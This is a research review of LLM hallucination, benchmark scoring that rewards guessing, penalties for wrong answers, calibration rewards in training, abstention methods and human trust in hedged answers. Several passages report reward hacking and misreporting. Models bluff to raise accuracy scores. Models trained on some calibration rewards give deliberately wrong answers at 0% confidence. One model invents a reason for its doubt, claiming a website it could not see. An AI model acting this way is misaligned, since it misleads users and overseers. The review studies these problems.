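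### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be free of hallucinations. The proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so that every model is wrong about at least one question. The paper adds that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop running.

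OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article accompanying the research, replies that models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It looks up the answers to a fixed set of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know".

This reply is convincing. Mohsin and colleagues count every output except the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", and in their argument about programs they assume that the model always answers yes or no. They show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must answer rather than abstain. They also invent the true answers for their proof, so it doesn't show how often a model errs on questions people really ask. The two groups agree on scoring, since Mohsin and colleagues also blame right-or-wrong grading for encouraging fabrication.

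### How ordinary grading favours guesses

Under ordinary grading, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is the better choice however small p is. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. People later learn outside school that false claims have bad consequences, but developers still judge models mostly by exam-style tests.

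*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes a test of two small OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The researchers first asked the questions alone, then added that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
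|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Given only the questions, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini overtook it only when it guessed too. Attempting another 61.7% of the questions raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points, so only about one in ten of the extra attempts succeeded. When it chose which questions to answer, 43% of its answers were right. An accuracy score gives no credit for leaving out questions the model would mostly have got wrong.

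Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult academic questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Model graders can also reward bluffing because they sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

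Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could give only false answers, attach 0% confidence to each and get a perfect calibration score. But that model would score zero for accuracy, so anyone who read both figures would see that its answers were wrong.

The survey shows what benchmarks reward, but not how much of today's guessing they cause. They probably cause some of it, because developers use scores to choose data, training methods and the version to release. OpenAI's article says only that hallucinations persist "partly" because of these incentives. Raters' preferences and training rewards also encourage guessing, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

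### A stated penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a rule to each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.

The confidence threshold t determines the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, answering with confidence p earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Setting L/(1 + L) equal to t gives L = t/(1 − t).

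Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer. Under ordinary grading, guessing earns 0.6 points on average. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and the model should decline.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
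| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Graders can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for "I don't know".

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Those exams tell candidates the rule in advance, but most AI tests with penalties have not told the model. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule added to the benchmarks that developers already care about. They think another specialised hallucination test would have little effect while most prominent scores still reward guessing.

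Like a proper scoring rule, the scheme gives a model its best expected score when it acts on its real confidence. But it collects less information, because a model that answers at a threshold of 0.75 might be 76% or 99% sure. Running the same questions at several thresholds would give a narrower range for the model's confidence. At each threshold t, a model that follows the rule should be right on at least a fraction t of the questions it answers.

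### Do models obey the penalty?

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They expressed the rule as credit for abstaining. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they differ. The table gives average points per question. The last three columns subtract a point for each wrong answer.

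| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 1, stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, Grok 4 the most. The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included the penalty. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore reject a technique that makes the model more reliable.

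The check also raised scores when the researchers applied the penalty without stating it, so most of its advantage comes from penalising errors rather than from stating the penalty. Kalai and colleagues report that the check helped even with a stated penalty of zero, but they used a different version there, which picked the better of two answers, so that result doesn't show that the same technique does better under every scoring rule.

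Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were too confident to abstain nearly as often as they should have. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

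Models may already contain some of the information they need to report uncertainty. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten small open models on three sets of questions, including some questions that had no answer. Just before a model began its reply, the researchers compared its preference for the most likely first word of an answer with its preference for the most likely first word of a phrase such as "I don't know".

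This gap was a fairly good guide to whether a question had an answer. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, a model leaned more towards answering the answerable one 81% of the time on average. But the models also leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

The researchers traced the decision to typically about 5% of a model's components. Components that promote answering tend to act early, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small program trained on signals from these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did.

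So a model may answer a question it has some reason to decline, and better incentives therefore look worthwhile. But Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody could answer from the information given. A model may have much weaker signs that it lacks the answer to a question about an obscure birthday.

### Tests that now penalise errors

Two months after the proposal, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, which an automated system wrote from authoritative sources. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a partly right answer or a refusal earns 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

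The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and state that abstaining is better than being wrong. They don't give the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can't infer that the scoring makes an answer worthwhile at 51% confidence. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident follows the instructions sensibly but loses points for doing so.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the leading models now score far higher. The table shows two models from each version. The shares of wrong answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon's share of right answers, are approximate and calculated from the published figures.

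| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly but comes third on the net score, behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one roughly 70% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) put that rate at 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Anthropic's best score has therefore risen because its models know more. Google's leading model also declines far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a rate of 50% in April 2026. The questions have changed since then, so the comparison over time is rough.

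Developers have begun to publish such scores, but not consistently. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a net score. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 does too. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 instead quoted plain accuracy on SimpleQA, although the benchmark's designers had not intended accuracy to be the headline figure.

Composite rankings may matter more, since they attract more attention than any single test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index that now combines nine evaluations. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding wrong answers on the same questions counts for 5%. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam counts for another 10% and is still marked only right or wrong. The index partly does what Kalai and colleagues wanted, though a developer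 can still gain much more by improving a model's accuracy than by having it abstain when unsure.

The company also runs a legal benchmark, outside the index, in which a task scores zero if the finished document contains any material hallucination. This should discourage a model from inventing a case to complete an otherwise good brief. But failing to finish the brief also scores zero, so a model that would otherwise fail loses no points by making something up.

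### Scoring well by refusing

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 on AA-Omniscience at launch and ranked fourth out of 36. But they point out that no real model came close, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The problem has since shrunk, because a score of 0 is now 54 points behind the leader. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, however, refusing everything would have beaten all four models when the penalty was 3 or 9.

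The hallucination rate is much easier to exploit. It divides a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not fully right, including refusals. MiniCPM5-1B had the best rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. This tiny model presumably knew few of the answers and declined nearly all the questions.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, the rate doubles to 10/20, although it makes no new errors. The net score is a better guide because it rises from 50 to 70.

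The overall index uses the hallucination rate, and a model that refused every AA-Omniscience question would earn 5 of the 15 points available for that test. GPT-5's launch results would have earned about 4.9. Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10, so the best models would no longer score higher by refusing every question, but a weak model still could.

### Who chooses the threshold?

A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could kill someone, so no single penalty suits both. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and argue that grading can be fair at any confidence threshold as long as the question states it. A model that adjusts well to stated thresholds could then score best at all of them.

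That works for grading, but people choosing an assistant still have to decide which threshold fits their own use. On the figures above, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. A penalty that low suits someone who wants a guess whenever it has at least a one in three chance of being right. With a larger penalty, Gemini scores higher. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers would let readers apply their own penalty.

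Users also rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties but keep guessing when a user asks what year something happened. Their experiment can't rule this out, because it tested only whether models respond to the rule.

The scheme also doesn't score hedges. "I think it was 1946, but I'm not sure" counts as an answer, and if the year is wrong, it receives the same penalty as an unhedged error. This matters because abstaining can discard many correct answers, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories (right, wrong and abstained) as deliberately simple and would like future tests to score hedges too. Until then, a threshold score can measure whether a model abstains when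 it should, but not whether it expresses doubt in the answers it does give.

### Scores without error bars

People who test AI models often don't report the uncertainty in their own results. Artificial Analysis's summary of its October 2026 results gives the top three scores as 54, 48 and 46, without uncertainty intervals. The company ran each model through the questions once. Jackson and colleagues justify single runs by reporting that when they repeated the original test ten times with a sample of models, the scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.005, at most half a point on the 100-point scale.

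Repeating the same questions shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the score depends on which questions the company chose. The physicists in Ottawa had the same problem when they repeatedly dropped the same measuring rule. For Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and 22% wrong, the points per question have a standard deviation of about 0.83. Dividing by the square root of 3,000 questions gives 0.015, so the 95% interval around its score of 46 is about three points either way. Gemini 4 Carbon's eight-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two-point gap between the Claude models could easily be.

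Many benchmarks are much smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for 10% of the Artificial Analysis index, has 66 tasks. If a model attempts each task once and solves half of them, its score has a margin of error of about 12 points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the error from the model's inconsistency but not the error from having so few tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, recommends publishing a standard error with every score and accounting for questions that come in related groups, such as several about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Accounting for the grouping more than triples the standard error on some popular benchmarks.

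Miller also recommended comparing two models question by question. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini got 21.8% and 20.2% right when both guessed. Each figure has an interval of roughly 1.2 points either way, and the intervals overlap. But much of the uncertainty in each score comes from how hard the questions are, which affects both models alike because they answered the same ones. Kalai and colleagues compared the answers in pairs and got a p-value below 0.01 for the difference.

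Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warned in a 2025 paper that the usual formula for confidence intervals can make them too narrow on small benchmarks. If a model solves all 30 problems in a mathematics competition, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail a similar problem. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

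## Training models with a reward for calibration

In Kalai and colleagues' tests, models guessed less when the question stated a penalty for wrong answers, but they still guessed far too often when the penalty was high. Developers can also build such a penalty into training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from MIT called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which trains a model to state its confidence as a number. The reward depends on both whether the answer is correct and how well the stated confidence scores under a proper scoring rule.

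### How the reward works

In RLCR, the model answers a question, comments on what might be wrong with its answer, and then states its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Ordinary training on checkable questions gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between q and that reward.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
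|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q², which equals p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true confidence, for an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

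Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that Iceland joined the United Nations in 1946 and a 40% chance that it joined in 1944. Answering 1946 with 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for answering 1946 with 100% confidence and 0.16 for answering 1944 with 40% confidence.

A model could also get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR this earns a reward of 0, and an honest attempt earns at least that much on average. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, without the reward for correctness, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

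In the bottom row of the table, a right answer with 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies AI agents that use tools, warns that this overlap between the rewards for right and wrong answers may make training sensitive to the data. One remedy it tests is to multiply the Brier score by one third. A right answer then earns at least 0.67, and the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence.

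### Why a logarithmic penalty can fail

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, and base models learn from a version of it when they predict the next word. If it replaced the Brier score, the reward would add ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. A model with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 for giving its best answer and honestly reporting 50% confidence. It would get 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer would get a higher reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

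Damani and colleagues prove which scoring rules avoid this. At any confidence q, the penalty on a right answer may exceed the penalty on a wrong one by no more than the reward for being right. With the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which is never above 1. With the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 5 would make deliberate errors worthwhile only below about 2%, but no finite reward removes the problem entirely.

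The logarithmic score doesn't cause this problem in next-word training because the text determines what the model has to predict. Under RLCR, the model chooses the answer its confidence will be scored on, so it can choose one it knows is wrong.

The researchers confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five numbers with unknown odds and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right, and report 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score answered −1 nearly every time, so its calibration error was zero even though it got no answers right. The model trained with the Brier score got 34% right, with a calibration error of 0.02.

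Ma and colleagues reward the answer and the confidence separately, so a model can't gain calibration by giving worse answers. The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right and the outcome of the particular attempt, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. This can still encourage the model to exaggerate. For example, if the two parts count equally and the model can't tell which 70% of its attempts are right, the target is 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one, and the model does best by stating 85%. Using only the share of right attempts would remove this incentive, but it would also stop rewarding the model for telling its right attempts from its wrong ones.

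### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and answering it requires combining facts from two of them. The researchers removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model regularly got questions it could not answer from the text.

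They tested it on HotpotQA questions that came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, and on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense. The "separate classifier" in the table is a second model they trained to judge the first one's answers.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
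|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, but the accuracy figures have margins of about three points, so the drop could easily be chance. Resolution also improved. Given one right and one wrong answer, the RLCR model was more confident in the right one 69% of the time. For the model rewarded only for correctness, the figure was 50%, no better than chance, because it stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer.

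One test question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. Both models named the wrong person, the ordinary one with 100% confidence and the RLCR model with 25%. The RLCR model's lower confidence was useful, but the model made up the reason for it. It wrote that the society's website did not give the winner, although it had no way to look at the website.

*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, says that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90% on both familiar and new tasks. The 90% reduction was on HotpotQA. On the six unfamiliar datasets, the error fell by a little over half on average, to 0.21, which is still large.

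The RLCR model's calibration error varied widely between question sets, and was only 0.06 on trivia. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, the model got 12% right with an error of 0.34, which must be mostly overconfidence because a model that is nearly always wrong has little room to be underconfident. On common-sense questions it got 91% right with an error of 0.30, which by the same reasoning must be mostly underconfidence. The model seems to have kept a level of confidence that suited its training questions and adjusted it too little when the difficulty changed. The ordinary model had a lower error on the common-sense questions, 0.09, but only because it is always nearly certain and those questions are easy.

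The RLCR model's stated confidences could also be inconsistent. When it gave several different answers to one unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier also reached 0.10 and was better than RLCR at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When they started from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

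The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to reflect on possible mistakes did, so developers can't get most of this benefit through a better prompt. When the RLCR model skipped its written analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also tried the logarithmic score on HotpotQA. The model did slightly worse than with the Brier score, with 59.5% accuracy and an error of 0.07, but it did not start giving wrong answers on purpose. They suspect that this depends on the questions and the model's size.

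### Where in a response to state confidence

A percentage at the end of a long piece of reasoning can't show which step is doubtful. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared two places for the warning. They trained one model to state its confidence after the answer, with a reward that is algebraically the same as RLCR's. They trained another to write a marker meaning "uncertain" whenever its reasoning reached a step that looked unreliable. The second model earned these rewards:

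| Outcome | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

These values follow the same order as OpenAI's ranking of confident and hedged answers, but they also determine when to hedge. An answer with probability p of being right earns 7p − 2 on average without the marker and 3.5p with it, so the model should use the marker when its chance of being right is below about 57%. A developer could change the values to make the marker more or less frequent.

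For the model that stated its confidence at the end, training reduced calibration error from 0.357 to 0.036 across five sets of factual questions and raised accuracy from 24.5% to 27.4%. The model stated more than 50% confidence on 88.5% of its wrong answers before training and on 3.2% afterwards. Rescaling the untrained model's confidences with a single fitted number reduced calibration error to 0.185, but 69% of the wrong answers still had more than 50% confidence.

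After training with the marker, 59% of wrong answers carried a warning, up from 38%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%. Much of that gain may come from finishing the answer, because the untrained model left out the final answer line in about 41% of its replies and the trained model almost never did.

Guo and colleagues then used each signal to decide when a system should look up documents and try again. The model with end-of-answer confidence got 41.6% of questions right and searched on 48% of them. The model with the marker got 40.9% right and searched on 61%. Stating confidence at the end was slightly more efficient for deciding whether to trust a finished answer. But the marker appeared throughout the responses rather than only near the end, when the model could still change course. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the two ideas by training a model to state confidence in both its reasoning and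 its answer.

### Learning to abstain or selecting answers

A model can learn to say "I don't know" instead of stating a confidence level, or a separate program can decide which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared these approaches using Qwen3-14B. With a confidence threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining earned 0. This is Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule on a different scale.

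For the first approach, the researchers trained the model itself with this score. For the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a selector, a second version of the model that estimates the chance an answer is right. They calibrated its estimates on separate questions and showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded t. A simpler filter used the original model's judgement of its answer, calibrated in the same way. The table shows results on trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and includes only the best of four versions of the trained model.

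| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Model trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Original model with calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Original model with trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. The trained models' results varied so much between runs that the researchers could not tell which training changes helped. The selector also had an advantage in the comparison because it learned from 2,000 questions, while the other models learned from 504.

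The difficulty may come partly from how this kind of training works, which is by comparing several responses to the same question and reinforcing those that score above the others. If every response attempts an answer, a right one scores exactly one point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold, so the penalty can't train the model to abstain unless the model already abstains sometimes. Guo and colleagues describe a similar limit on confidence scores, since the training only shifts probability among responses the model already produces.

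Rewards for abstaining also provide less information than RLCR does. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so it learned only whether its confidence was above 50%. When they asked it for its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

Terven and colleagues repeated their test on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, without recalibrating. The selector still beat the filter, but its average score was −0.012, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones quite well, but its probabilities were too inaccurate for the chosen thresholds. A developer would need to recalibrate such a selector for new kinds of question, and might not know when the questions had changed.

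### Answers that are hard to mark

All of these methods need questions with known answers and a program that can reliably recognise a right answer. For one HotpotQA question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the official answer was "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The grader required an exact match, so it would have marked this wrong. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 were correct in meaning although exact matching had marked them wrong. A model trained on such marks learns the chance that the grader will accept its wording, which may be lower than the chance that its answer is right.

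Useful replies usually contain many claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) found a way to reward a whole paragraph for calibration. They define a text as calibrated if it lets a reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For instance, a doctor who reads that condition A is 60% likely should be able to assign a sensible probability to each possible diagnosis.

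The researchers had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarised these into a single paragraph, basing its confidence in each claim on how often the claim appeared. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same band, for example, that claim would be stated with about 90% confidence. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph about the subject of a trivia question. A program simulating the reader then used only that paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. Llama's reward was the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer, so 60% gave a reward of −0.51 and 10% gave −2.30. The logarithmic score doesn't encourage deliberately wrong paragraphs here, because Llama can't choose which answer the reader is scored on. Such a paragraph would lower the probability of the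 true answer and result in a heavy penalty.

The resulting paragraphs led to much better calibrated forecasts than those of a model trained only to be factual, and were about as accurate or more so. This held for both human and simulated readers. Llama's training also carried over to science questions, biomedical questions and biographies of 500 people, none of which it had covered. But readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the study doesn't show how people would combine the stated confidence with their own knowledge.

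A paragraph can also become more accurate by becoming vaguer. Llama's biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren", and stated with certainty that he had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. Band and colleagues attribute part of the higher accuracy on biographies to such less precise claims, which are easier to get right. Training on long answers therefore needs to reward informative claims as well as calibration.

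*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a small model to state its confidence in each claim separately. Two of its versions combine these figures into one for the whole response, one by multiplying them and the other by taking the lowest. Three claims at 90% give 73% under the first rule and 90% under the second. Multiplying is correct only if the claims are independent, and claims in the same argument often are not.

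According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier calibration rewards all apply to a single output, and none trains an agent to predict whether a long task will eventually succeed.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests provide a different kind of evidence, because entrants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. As with rain forecasts, the organisers score them once the outcome is known. *FutureEval* describes one such programme, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Developers compete for $175,000 in prizes a year by entering bots that use AI to make forecasts. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

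Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, which ranks individual models, uses a score based on the logarithmic rule. Every entrant forecasts the same events and none can choose an easy one, so the ranking avoids the flaw that affects RLCR-style training.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

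| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, so the teams were statistically tied, though this doesn't prove they were equally good. Four of the professionals individually ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the tie applies only to the best bots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a separate test against people with exceptional forecasting records.

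To match professionals under a proper scoring rule, a bot needs probabilities that are reasonably well calibrated and that distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The best AI systems can therefore report uncertainty well when their score depends on it. But developers build these systems for that score, and a contest bot has to give a probability every time, whereas an assistant can answer without stating its uncertainty. The skill also may not extend to every kind of prediction. For example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was highly overconfident about which geometry conjectures it could settle.

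## How people respond to hedged answers

An assistant's stated confidence is useful only if people take notice of it. Experiments have tested whether hedges help people judge which answers are right, whether hedges make people trust the source less, and whether people would choose an assistant that hedges. The results may differ across these questions, since someone could judge answers better because of an assistant's hedges and still switch to a rival that sounds more certain.

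### Judging whether an answer is right

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that an AI model's answer was correct. Each participant saw 40 questions, with the model's answer and usually an explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely.

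In the first part, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 participants read replies that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers used all three wordings for each question, showing them to different participants. They then simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

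The table compares the models' own confidence with people's confidence in the models. "Right rated higher" is the chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
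| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, right rated higher | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2, right rated higher | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, right rated higher | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between people and models.

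The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the matched wording, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three wordings that worked best on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" covered confidence up to 65% and "sure" began above 75%. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the improvement was smaller but still clear, with a calibration error of 0.20 and a 65% chance of rating the right answer higher.

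Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. An assistant that adds three paragraphs of reasoning after "I'm not sure" may therefore weaken that warning.

Participants in this study who saw exam questions also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. Matched wording helped them tell more often that an answer was doubtful, but it did not raise the share they got right, because they had no better answer to replace it with. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

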